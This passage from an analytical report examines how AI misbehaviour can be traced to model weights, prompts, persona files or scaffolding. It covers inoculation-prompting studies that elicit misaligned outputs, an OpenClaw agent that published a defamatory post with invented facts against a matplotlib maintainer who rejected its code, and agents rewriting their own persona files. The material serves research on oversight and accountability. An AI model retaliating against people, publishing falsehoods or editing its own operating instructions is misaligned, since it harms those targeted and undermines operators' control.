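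The system prompt brought out the behavior in inoculated models but not in models with ordinary training. An investigator who removed the prompt from an inoculated model would see the behavior disappear and might wrongly attribute it to the prompt alone.

*Conditional misalignment* also reports an experiment that bears on the dispute over Grok. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They then tested it with wording nearly identical to two instructions that xAI had blamed for the MechaHitler posts, one about not being afraid to offend and the other about reflecting the tone of a post. The inoculated model gave harmful or hostile answers at an especially high rate, while the original GPT-4.1 did not. This supports the view that such instructions are dangerous only with certain weights, though it does not show that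 xAI trained Grok in a similar way.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its production models, according to *Conditional misalignment*. In that training, the models probably learn from their own outputs, which reduced but did not eliminate later misalignment in the paper's tests. After GPT-4.1 learned from false answers to trivia questions, the original inoculation prompt brought out misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if the false answers were its own and 21.6% if they came from another model.

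Because inoculation prompts are ordinary English, users can bring the behavior back by typing something similar. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replaced the prompt with an invented token that they removed before release. This made the behavior harder to trigger, but they concluded it was still in the model.

Searching for prompts worded like the original may not find every prompt that revives the behavior. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares prompts by their wording and by the internal activity they produce in the model. Similarity in activity better predicted whether a prompt would revive the behavior. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviors in one family of models. If the finding holds more widely, an investigator with only the text of a conversation could overlook the sentence that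 triggered a reply.

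## OpenClaw agents, their persona files and their operators, 2026

On February 11, 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Shambaugh had rejected the agent's code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to a computer, gives it a persona and leaves it running.

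ChatGPT's Nerdy persona affected later models through training, but an OpenClaw agent can change its own persona by editing a text file. The words that shaped the behavior of Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent, may have come from its operator, OpenClaw's developers or the agent itself. The operator, who remains anonymous, is probably the only one with records that could show which.

### The parts of an OpenClaw agent

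Peter Steinberger's OpenClaw appeared in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It runs continuously on the owner's computer or a rented server, sends text to a language model, and carries out the commands the model returns. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) notes that OpenClaw works with any language model and stores all its data locally, with no central server.

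Owners can also add skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes scripts for a particular task. People share them through a community registry called ClawHub.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists files including SOUL.md for the persona, AGENTS.md for operating rules, MEMORY.md for facts to keep between sessions, and HEARTBEAT.md for a checklist to follow at regular check-ins. OpenClaw puts these files and its own text into the model's input. A version of that text in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) tells the agent that it has "no independent goals" and should pause and ask if instructions conflict, though the wording in February may have differed.

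| Part | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Writes text and commands | The operator picks it, and its developer controls the weights |
| Built-in prompt | Sets general rules | OpenClaw's developers |
| SOUL.md and MEMORY.md | Hold the persona and the agent's notes | The operator and the agent |
| Timers | Wake the agent | The operator and the agent |
| Skills | Add instructions for a task or website | Whoever wrote the skill, and the operator |

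Timers wake the agent, so it can act when nobody has sent it a message. The operator can step in at any time by writing to it, editing its files or switching it off. The default persona file, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, ends with an invitation for the agent to change it: "This file is yours to evolve." The template also includes an instruction to tell the user about any edit.

### The attack and the 59-hour record

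After Shambaugh turned down the code, the agent posted a comment linking to its article attacking his "gatekeeping behavior". The comment, which Willison (2026) reproduces, added, "Judge the code, not the coder." The article was about 1,100 words long and included invented facts. The agent later published an apology but left the article online.

Shambaugh investigated the account in a series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He collected its public GitHub activity using a method from a reader, Robert Lehmann. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and it published the attack 8 hours into that period.

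Nobody works like that by hand, so a program was almost certainly running the account. But an operator needs only a few seconds to tell an agent what to write, and such a message would leave no trace on GitHub, so the record cannot show whether the operator directed the attack. Shambaugh took the record as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, but wrote in the same post that the operator's role was still unclear.

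### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement quoted on The Shamblog, the operator described the agent as a kind of social experiment in contributing to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs, set its own reminders for almost everything, and blog often about its work. When it reported a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

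The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. They said that when the agent reported the criticism that followed, their only reply was "you should act more professional". The statement also includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which is an admission if taken literally. It comes between two denials, so the operator probably left out a "not".

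A comment from the agent also placed the operator's guidance after the attack, but this is weak support. The agent named itself as its own deployer, and the guidance it quoted, about not wasting tokens on arguments, does not appear in the operator's account. Unlike Grok when it speculated about xAI, an OpenClaw agent may have real messages in its memory, but outsiders cannot tell whether this one was quoting them.

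Even if the operator's account is entirely true, the loss of control was limited. The operator had given the agent a public blog, let it publish without review and discouraged it from asking questions. The attack may have gone against the operator's wishes, but it was within the permissions they had granted. They also left the agent running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

### The persona file

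The operator published a SOUL.md file that opens with "Your a scientific programming God!" It includes instructions to have strong opinions, "call things out" and support free speech. The most relevant instruction, headed "Don't stand down", is not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". "The Only Real Rule" is not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game."

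Nothing in the persona file mentions Shambaugh or retaliation. Shambaugh quotes a commentator who called it "a very tame configuration", and he was struck that it contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. But the file is quite consistent with the attack, because an agent with these instructions could treat a rejection as bullying and a public post as pushing back.

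Rathbun's file also has no rule like "When in doubt, ask before acting externally," which appears in a default version that OpenClaw has distributed. If the agent started from that version, someone or something removed the line most relevant to publishing an attack.

### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that an operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent.

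His evidence is strongest against the last possibility. The agent researched and published long posts faster than a person could have, and their style was typical of a language model, whereas the operator's statement rambled and had spelling mistakes. This suggests that a model wrote the article, but it doesn't show whether the operator asked for it, because the model would have written it just as quickly either way.

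Shambaugh had to rely mostly on motive and the operator's word to choose between the first two explanations. The agent apologized and attacked nobody else, which does not look like trolling, and few people would have expected the post to become famous. But the operator was anonymous, waited six days and produced no private logs. Someone also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading, though Shambaugh thought unconnected opportunists were more likely responsible. His 75% estimate is reasonable, but the evidence is also consistent with a noticeably higher probability of a directed attack.

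### Who wrote the persona file

Shambaugh's 75% covered two possibilities, to which he did not give separate odds. The operator might have written the file to be combative, or the agent might have made it combative through repeated edits, and he suspected a mixture of the two.

The misspellings "Your a" and "ammendment" suggest a human author. Shambaugh thought many of the other lines sounded like AI, which would fit the agent having edited the file itself. The operator said they did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared. They also said the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for agents, where it might have picked up new ideas.

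OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* offers a prompt that owners can paste into an agent to make it rewrite its persona. Many of Rathbun's AI-sounding lines (on brevity, humor, swearing and "charm over cruelty") match this prompt almost word for word. If they came from it, OpenClaw's developers supplied the wording and the agent probably made the edit, most likely because the operator asked. The lines would then be poor evidence of gradual drift.

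The same prompt includes the instruction to "delete every rule that sounds corporate", which might explain the missing rule about asking first, but it is unclear whether the prompt existed before the attack. *OpenClaw的班味儿太重?* (2026), a Chinese post that credits the prompt to OpenClaw's author, is dated February 14, three days after the attack. The prompt may well be older than the post. If it is not, the operator published a different file from the one the agent was using on February 11.

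The line "Don't stand down" is not in OpenClaw's prompt. It is the only line with curly apostrophes in the file as Shambaugh reproduced it. He had found curly apostrophes in the operator's statement but not in the agent's posts. The operator may therefore have typed the line elsewhere and pasted it in, but a different model might also have used curly apostrophes.

A dated history of the persona file would show when each line appeared. Shambaugh asked for one before the operator came forward, but the operator published only a single version. Even a full history might mislead, because the agent could have saved a sentence that the operator typed in a chat, so an investigator would also need the chat log. The agent's blog had a nearly identical copy of the file, but this adds little evidence because the operator could post there too.

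### What rotating models does to attribution

The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Each company might have logs of the requests it handled, but an investigator would first have to learn which model was running when the agent wrote the attack, and the operator has not said.

Without that, nobody can run a proper swap test. If a researcher gives the persona file to one model and it responds politely to a rejection, the file might still have caused the attack in combination with another model. One company's model might also have added an instruction that another company's model later followed.

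An agent's model also appears to affect whether it edits its own persona file. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes OpenClaw agents that read posts on Moltbook. Less capable models left their persona files unchanged, while some advanced ones edited them, and MiniMax-M2.1 was especially active. Stricter initial safety instructions greatly reduced the editing. Knowing which models Rathbun used would help in judging how likely it was to have rewritten its own persona.

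### Later experiments

No one appears to have published a rerun with Rathbun's file. In the closest experiment, reported in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, changing only the persona file, only the model or only the operating rules.

The persona files made the largest difference. An agent with a terse "Oracle" file averaged 9 words per post or comment, and one with an "Explainer" file averaged 261. The averages for the five models ranged from 92 to 216 words. A "Contrarian" file roughly tripled the rate of phrases such as "I disagree", from 10.8 to 32.7 per 100 sentences.

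This makes it plausible that a file like Rathbun's could produce a combative agent. But the researchers designed the personas to be as different as possible, so the comparison does not show that persona files generally matter more than models. Each condition also had only one agent, and none faced a rejection like Shambaugh's.

Wilson and colleagues did not let the agents edit their persona files and left self-editing to future work. They cited Rathbun as a documented case of personality drift, though Shambaugh had treated drift only as a possibility.

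Restoring an old persona file may not restore the old behavior. In a small experiment, *Layered Mutability* (2026) gave a model a cautious self-description, replaced it with a decisive one, and let the model build up memories. When the researcher restored the cautious description but kept the memories, the model still tended toward quick action. A faithful rerun of the Rathbun case would therefore need the agent's memory from February 11 as well as its persona and model.

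### Moltbook and the timing of posts

Moltbook, where Rathbun had spent time, opened in late January 2026. About 17,000 people controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. The agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a lobster-themed religion and wrote manifestos against humanity, and many observers took this as spontaneous machine behavior.

Moltbook supplied some of the agents' instructions. Willison explains that the site installs itself as an OpenClaw skill. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), the skill has the agent download a file from Moltbook every 30 minutes and follow the instructions in it, which encourage agents to "be the friend who shows up". Moltbook's owners could therefore change what thousands of agents read by editing one file.

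Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate posts that agents made on a schedule from posts that people had prompted. The idea was that timers produce regular intervals and people do not. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, or CoV:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts ÷ mean interval

A low value means steady posting. Li called agents below 0.5 autonomous and those above 1.0 human-influenced. Here are three invented agents, each with the minimum of five posts:

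| Hours between posts | Mean | Standard deviation | CoV | Li's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 5, 3 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.18 | Autonomous |
| 0.5, 0.5, 1, 14 | 4 | 5.8 | 1.44 | Human-influenced |
| 4, 4, 4, 28 | 10 | 10.4 | 1.04 | Human-influenced |

The third agent shows a weakness in the method. It could have woken every four hours without fail but found nothing worth posting for a day. Its posts would then be irregular even though its timer was regular and nobody intervened.

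Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over 14 days. Only 9,838 of the agents had posted often enough to classify. Li classified 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as in between.

"Human-influenced" here covers an agent whose owner asks it to post about a subject, and does not mean a person posing as a bot. Li says that the method cannot tell manipulation from testing or ordinary collaboration. Shambaugh misread this when he cited the study for an estimate that 54% of Moltbook activity came from "humans masquerading as bots". The figure is also a share of classifiable agents, not of activity, and agents in the autonomous group typically posted about twice as often.

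### Testing the method

Li expected other signs of human influence to agree with the timing, but promotional language, similar markers and the characteristics of the owners' X accounts had almost no association with CoV. Li argues that these signals capture different kinds of influence. That is possible, but it means they don't support the timing method.

The main validation therefore comes from a shutdown, when Moltbook went offline after a security breach and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand once it returned. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the return were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-operated agents came back first.

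The 36.9% baseline is doubtful because Li does not explain it and the study's overall figure for irregular agents is 54.8%. The lower figure may come from an earlier version that covered ten days. With 54.8% as the baseline, the difference shrinks from 51 percentage points to 33.

The shutdown also raises the CoV. Li removed intervals shorter than one second but does not report removing the outage. If an agent posted five times at exact four-hour intervals, went silent during a 44-hour outage, and then posted five more times at the same intervals, its CoV would be about 1.5 and Li's method would label it human-influenced. Agents that returned quickly had often been active before the shutdown and would have this gap in their records, while many agents in the overall figure posted only before or only after it. Some of the difference could therefore arise even if people had prompted none of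 the posts.

The length of the outage is also unclear. Li reports 44 hours, but the stated start and end times are about 68 hours apart, and the study counts comments from February 2, when the site was supposedly offline. A longer outage would make the distortion worse.

Li also draws opposite conclusions about which agents returned first. Li writes in one passage that human-operated agents did, but in another that scheduled agents needed no reconfiguration and resumed before people returned, which would explain why 47.9% of active agents looked autonomous from February 3 to 6. If every agent needed a person to reconnect it, an early return shows that its owner was paying attention, but not that the owner was choosing its posts. Li finished the study in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools and warns that errors may remain.

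Timing is better evidence that accounts shared a controller than that an agent is autonomous. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the first part of the study, nearly all on one day. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the typical gap between comments was 12 seconds. Independent agents would be unlikely to comment so close together. But steady timing does not prove that an agent is autonomous, because a script written by a person can also post at perfectly regular intervals.

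### Six viral phenomena

Li also searched for the first appearance of six subjects that had attracted attention and compared how common each was before and after the shutdown.

| Subject | Timing of first author | Decline after shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism, the lobster religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
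| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Anti-human manifestos | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classifiable | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not classifiable | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li emphasizes that none of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent, but this result is barely informative because only four of the first authors could be classified, and just 15.3% of all classifiable agents were autonomous. Four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 51% of the time (0.847⁴).

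The declines are ambiguous too. Li treats a drop of more than half as a sign that people had been sustaining discussion of a subject, but casual social posts in general fell by 60% after the restart. The keywords were also broad, with "existence" and "awareness" counted as talk of consciousness, so the first match may not have been the source of the viral claims. An author's average timing also cannot show whether a person prompted a particular post.

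The finding about "my human" has better support because it does not depend on timing. Moltbook's instructions suggested that an agent "share something you helped your human with today". The phrase therefore came at least partly from the platform's wording, though some readers saw it as a spontaneous expression of how agents regarded their owners.

### What other Moltbook studies add

Some evidence supports Li's view that people had a large role. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Zhang and colleagues, who found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours and took this as a sign of human prompting. There are other explanations for this timing. *Autoreflection* (2026) notes that OpenClaw agents often run on personal devices, and an agent cannot post while its laptop is asleep. Shambaugh found that Rathbun's daily pattern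 seemed to follow that of the American users it was answering.

Other findings make Li's model of a regular agent harder to accept. Li assumed that agents check in every four hours or more, but *Form Without Function* reports an interval of 30 minutes. The length of the cycle does not affect the CoV, but an agent that checks more often has more chances to skip a post. Brach and colleagues also count 14,122 authors who exceeded ten posts an hour, a rate that fits neither schedule. These authors could be people, scripts or agents posting in short bursts.

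Wilson and colleagues woke their agents every 20 minutes, but told them to create a post only "if inspired". Moltbook also made agents solve a math puzzle before a post became visible, so a failed puzzle could leave a gap in an otherwise steady record. These agents ran on a known schedule, with occasional manual restarts, and nobody told them what to write in each post. The CoV of the intervals between their posts would show how often Li's method mislabels such agents, but Wilson and colleagues did not report them.

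## Experiments that change one layer at a time

Swap tests, such as Wilson and colleagues' comparison of OpenClaw agents, measure the effect of one part while everything else is held at a single setting. If a behavior depends on two parts together, the same part can look harmless in one comparison and decisive in another.

### Two changes and four rates

Suppose a company gives its chatbot a new prompt and a new model, and the chatbot begins to insult customers. The company tests all four combinations and gets these invented rates of insulting replies:

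| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 1% | 4% |
| New prompt | 3% | 40% |

Together, the changes raised the rate by 39 points. Starting from the old system, an analyst who changes the prompt first will credit the prompt with 2 points and the model with 37. One who changes the model first will credit the model with 3 points and the prompt with 36. Both analysts use the same four numbers, and the arithmetic is correct in each case.

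The interaction is what remains after subtracting the separate effects:

interaction = both − prompt only − model only + neither = 40 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 34 points

So 34 of the 39 points appear only when the company makes both changes. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a study of models that control robots, averages the same difference over many settings. It treats a positive result as a sign that two inputs complement each other and a negative one as a sign that they are redundant or that one suppresses the other.

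The size of an interaction depends on how the separate effects are expected to combine. Here the new prompt alone triples the rate, and the new model alone quadruples it. If the effects multiplied instead of adding, the company would expect a rate of 12% with both changes. The actual rate is far higher than 12%, so the prompt and the model interact under either assumption.

A tester who never ran the new prompt with the new model would have predicted about 6%. xAI's experiments on Grok's July 2025 prompt seem to have had a different gap, since they varied the instructions but apparently not the model. Measuring an interaction also takes more data than measuring one rate, because the errors in all four rates combine. With 100 conversations per combination, the 34-point interaction in this example would have a margin of error of about 11 points. With 40 conversations per combination, the margin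 would be about 17 points.

### Dividing the 39 points

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a way to divide a joint effect without choosing an order. *Compositional RL* (2026) describes the calculation: add the parts one at a time, record how much each adds when it joins, and average over every possible order. With two parts there are only two orders:

- prompt: (2 + 36) ÷ 2 = 19 points
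- model: (3 + 37) ÷ 2 = 20 points

Each part gets its separate effect plus half of the interaction. *Compositional RL* notes that this is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal shares, a part that never changes anything gets nothing, and a part's shares in separate problems add up to its share in the combined problem. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) applies the rule to forecasts of loan losses, where an analyst could otherwise change the result by replacing the component models in a different order.

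If the company restored the old prompt, the rate would fall from 40% to 4%, a drop of 36 points rather than the 19 attributed to the prompt. Restoring the old model instead would cut the rate by 37 points. These two drops add up to far more than 39 points because most of the insults need both changes, so undoing either one prevents them.

In a second invented case, the prompt alone raises the rate from 1% to 40%, the model alone does the same, and both together also give 40%. The Shapley value gives each part 19.5 points, almost the same as in the first case, but the interaction is now −39 points. Restoring the old prompt achieves nothing, because the new model is enough to keep the rate at 40%. A company that reported only the shares would leave out this fact, which is the one it most needs when deciding what to fix.

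The shares also don't measure fault. They would still be 19 and 20 if the prompt's author had tested it carefully with the old model and a colleague had then switched models without repeating the tests.

Real systems can behave much like the first example. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) divided the work of search agents into four roles and tested all 16 ways of assigning those roles to a model trained with reinforcement learning. In one Llama model, giving only the reasoning role to the trained version raised the score by 0.1 points, yet reasoning had a Shapley value of 10.3. Nearly all of that value came from combinations with other roles, especially decision-making. In a Qwen model, reasoning alone added 18.8 points, close to its Shapley value of 20.6.

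*More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components: tool use, reasoning, reflection, memory and planning. On 100 math problems, an agent with all five solved 24%, while one with only tools, reasoning and reflection solved 43%. Planning had a Shapley value of −5.7 points, which means that adding it lowered the score by a weighted average of 5.7 points across the combinations. This is a good reason to try removing planning, but the average includes agents nobody would deploy, such as those without tools. A developer who wants to know what planning does in a particular product has to test that product without it.

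### Four choices behind a forum agent

*Toward Agentic Governance* (Zhang, Chu and Krishnan, 2026) is the most direct attempt to compare the parts of a deployed agent. The study examined four choices: the model version, whether the developer releases the weights, the provider, and the system prompt. The researchers took samples from about 71,000 exchanges on Reddit and Moltbook, each a post and a comment that challenged it. They gave these samples to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, and sorted the responses into substantive replies, brief acknowledgments and declines.

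Each experiment changed one of the four choices. The researchers could not run every combination because, for example, Claude has no open-weight version. The study can therefore show that a choice matters in some setting, but not how much of the total variation each choice explains.

Its most striking comparison concerns r/buildapc, a Reddit forum about building computers. Two of the configurations include Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent.

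| Configuration | Challenges declined | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 through the API | 8% | ±4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, with its default prompt | 7% | ±1.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, under the default model name | 32% | ±15 points |

The default name, "opus", pointed to whichever version Anthropic was serving at the time, so two testers who used it on different days could get different models without being told. In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues attribute the 25-point gap between the last two rows to an unannounced version change.

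An appendix to the same paper instead attributes about 2.5 points to the model version, 12.5 to Claude Code's scaffolding and 10 to its default system prompt. The main text also attributes most of the gap to the scaffolding and the prompt, but a summary table still lists all 25 points as the effect of the version.

The sample is also small, with only 40 responses per configuration. The 32% rate represents about 13 declines. The difference from 7% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true gap could easily be 10 points or 40. Each response accounts for 2.5 points, so 12.5 points is five responses and 10 points is four. Zhang and colleagues call the division approximate and acknowledge that the margins overlap.

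If the scaffolding and default prompt add 22.5 points to the share of challenges declined, they should have raised it for Opus 4.7 too, but that model declined 7% with them and 8% without. An interaction between the model version and Claude Code could explain this. If the appendix's 2.5 points are the effect of changing the version without Claude Code, Opus 4.6 would decline about 10.5% of challenges through the API, a rate that the paper does not give. Changing from Opus 4.7 to 4.6 would then add 2.5 points through the API and 25 points in Claude Code. On these figures, the interaction is 22.5 points, and Shapley averaging attributes 13.75 points to the version and 10.25 to Claude Code, including its prompt.

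The version therefore accounts for a tenth of the gap or all of it, depending on the order of subtraction, and for a little more than half when the two orders are averaged. With so few responses, none of these figures is reliable. The 32% configuration also ran under the default name, while the researchers fixed the version explicitly in the others, so some unrecorded default setting may have differed. Running both versions through both routes, with a few hundred responses each, would settle the question for this forum, but might not for others, since the gap was close to zero on two Moltbook communities.

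### Stronger and weaker results in the same study

The comparison of two OpenAI models is better evidence that the version matters, because the researchers accessed both through the API and collected about 2,700 responses from each. GPT-5.4 declined 12.6% of challenges and GPT-5.5 declined 40.5%. The gap ranged from 3.3 percentage points on r/buildapc to 50.3 on r/Showerthoughts, a forum for idle observations. Zhang and colleagues later describe the same 27.9-point difference as a replication in another experiment. That experiment collected only about 500 responses, but the margins of error given there fit the original 2,700, so it is probably the same result reported twice.

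In the baseline experiment, "declined" means that the model predicted a person would not reply, not that an agent refused to answer. Under the default prompt, the model had to predict what the original poster would write back, and output a special marker if a typical user would not reply.

In another experiment, the researchers used a fixed set of posts and varied which community the prompt said they came from. Claude Opus 4.7 declined 96.9% of the time when the prompt named r/buildapc, compared with 7% in the earlier test. The two rates are not comparable because the posts and the instructions both differed, but the gap shows that neither rate is a general measure of how Claude behaves on that forum.

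System prompts had the largest effects, at least when they dictated the outcome. When six models were told to decline every challenge, Claude declined 93.5% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 94.2%, and the other four at least 99.9%. When told always to reply, none of the six declined. Predictably, a prompt that specified the answer had more influence than a change of model, and a weaker instruction would have produced a different ranking.

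The study's clearest interaction between prompt and model came from a policy in the prompt that required the model to answer substantive challenges but allowed it to ignore dismissive or irrelevant ones. Without the policy, Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B both declined 0.0% of challenges. With it, Qwen declined 33.4% and Llama still declined 0.0%. Both models have about 8 billion parameters and ran on the same software, and each rate comes from 10,000 responses.

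The researchers' software may have missed some of Llama's refusals. They checked ten responses that Llama gave when told to decline everything and that the software had classified as substantive. Five were refusals with an explanation. But the software recognized more than nine in ten of Llama's refusals in that test, so this error is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

### Open and closed weights

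Zhang and colleagues put most weight on a comparison of "visible" and "hidden" challenges. All four models with closed weights declined more often when the challenge was visible, by 3.9 to 31.3 points. The open-weight models declined less often when it was visible or showed almost no difference. An earlier paper had attributed this pattern to how people access a model. Based on the new results, Zhang and colleagues associate it with whether the developer releases the weights.

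Releasing a model's weights doesn't change them, so it cannot itself change how the model responds. Release could only be a marker for something else, such as differences in training or size. The open models had 7 to 20 billion parameters, and the researchers estimate that the closed ones had more than 200 billion. Researchers would need to test open models as large as the closed ones to separate the effect of size from that of release policy. The closed models also came from only two companies, so their results may reflect those companies' training habits.

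The prompts create a more basic problem. In the visible condition, the prompt included the challenge and gave the model the option not to respond. In the hidden condition, the prompt omitted the challenge and instructed the model to write a response to whatever the other user might have said. A model that follows instructions closely would decline less often in the hidden condition simply because it was instructed to respond, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of whether other people can see the challenge.

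It does contain a fairly well-measured interaction between scaffolding and whether a challenge is visible or hidden. In Claude Code, Opus 4.7 declined 51.3% of visible challenges and 20.0% of hidden ones, a gap of 31.3 points. Through the API, without the scaffolding, it declined 40.5% and 35.4%, a gap of 5.1 points. On r/buildapc, the same scaffolding made almost no difference to the same model, so a developer who checked only that forum would have wrongly concluded that the scaffolding was harmless everywhere.

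### Finding the agent and the step

When a team of agents fails, an investigator has to find which agent made the mistake and at which step. One agent might plan a task, another search the web and a third write the answer, and an early mistake can pass from agent to agent before anyone notices it. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models can find such mistakes by reading the logs. The standard test is Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which people marked the agent responsible and the "decisive" step, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed.

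*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one run in which agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12, an agent retrieved a table that listed *Demon Slayer* tenth. At step 16, another agent left the film out of its comparison, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. The table was correct and the final step only repeated the count, so step 16 was the decisive step.

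At first, models were poor at finding these steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports the original benchmark's step accuracies as 25.5% for its short logs and 8.8% for its long ones. Recent models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, on reading logs and naming the decisive step. The short logs averaged 9 steps and the long ones 29. The percentages for the long logs are consistent with a sample of only 28 runs, so each run would change the accuracy by 3.6 points.

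Deng and colleagues have the best results on the full benchmark. Their method first maps which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then marks suspicious steps, traces their effects forward, and has a language model choose among the candidates. With one of three underlying models, it found the exact step in 52.7% of runs, compared with 43.5% for the best of seven other methods.

| Method and test | Right agent | Exact step |
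|---|---|---|
| Commercial models asked directly, short Who&When logs | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Commercial models asked directly, long Who&When logs | 57–82% | 25–39% |
| Tracing dependencies, all of Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Tracing dependencies, runs with one planted error | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The last row uses 300 text runs from *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark of 12,326 failures. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then inserts an error, so the step where each failure began is known. Most of the improvement over the row above comes from the change of test. The same underlying model, given the whole log and asked for the step where the failure began, scored 17.9% on Who&When and 69.7% on these runs. A planted error may be easier to spot than a natural one, and a natural failure may not have a single cause.

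### What the accuracy figures measure

High accuracy doesn't always require reading the log. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was correct for 67% to 96% of failures on three of their own sets of customer-service runs. In most of those failures the agent had given up, and the convention was to label the point where it stopped. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step, after which the task could no longer be completed, in only 66 of 596 failures. For those 66, always naming the last step did little better than chance.

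Who&When is less vulnerable to this shortcut. Always naming the first step is correct for 15.9% of its short logs, and always naming the last step is correct for about 12% of its long ones. The best recent methods clearly beat both rules, but the original result for long logs did not.

Experts also disagree about which steps were at fault. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Tanjim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three specialists independently reviewed 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one specialist blamed, all three blamed 16.2%, two blamed 27.8%, and only one blamed 56.1%. The paper concludes that a failure often has several plausible explanations and that earlier benchmarks marked reasonable answers as wrong. The evidence supports this, but the specialists could mark as many steps as they liked, so these figures may understate how often they agreed on the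 main error. They also judged from logs, and rerunning the system might have resolved some disagreements.

Even with perfect information, the agent held responsible for a failure can depend on how responsibility is defined. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, consider an agent that invents a fact and a second agent whose job is to check it. If the checker misses the error, they attribute the failure to the checker, because the system could still have recovered until then. Under the Who&When definition, the first agent would be responsible, because its error came earlier and correcting it would also have prevented the failure.

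Failures are much easier to trace with complete logs. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures with such logs, including the prompts and other text that each agent received. An automated investigator found the responsible agent in 65.9% of them and the exact step in 30.3%. Given only what the agents had written, without their inputs or the system's settings, it found the agent in 54% and the step in 17%. Outsiders studying a public chatbot usually lack those inputs and settings too, and often see only its final reply.

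### Reading a log and rerunning it

Most of these methods predict what would have happened if a step had gone differently. Deng and colleagues' system, for instance, uses a language model to judge whether a correction would have saved the run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that such predictions are not enough, because someone reading a finished log cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. It proposes saving the agent's complete state, restoring it, and continuing the run with only the suspected part of the agent's history changed. This is a swap test on the agent's past, and it requires saving the state before anyone knows the run will fail.

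So far, rerunning has brought modest gains in accuracy. When Chen and colleagues let their investigator restart the system and test its candidate diagnoses, exact-step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%. The investigator could only test candidates it had already generated. A successful repair also doesn't necessarily identify the original mistake, because a late correction may fix a run that went wrong much earlier. *ReplayRCA* (2026) gives credit for any diagnosis whose correction works, and acknowledges that this need not be the earliest cause.

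Changing one event at a time can miss the cause. Suppose two agents independently report the same wrong price and a third relies on either report. Correcting only one report leaves the answer wrong, so a tester who tries them separately will conclude that neither caused the error. This is the redundant case from the arithmetic above, with a negative interaction. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) built 90 controlled cases to test whether methods could recover every minimal set of repairs. Replaying single events did not recover all the sets in any case, and replaying a stretch of the run did so in 10% of cases. An investigator therefore has to test some repairs together, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each additional event.

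## What auditors, regulators and courts can establish

Rerunning a failed agent requires its saved state, which usually only the developer has. Outside auditors can often access only the public product. Regulators can demand more, although most disclosure rules cover documents, not experiments. Courts may not need to know which component failed, because often they only have to decide who must pay for the result.

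### Four levels of access

The kind of access an investigator has determines which explanations they can test.

| Access | An attribution it permits | One it does not permit |
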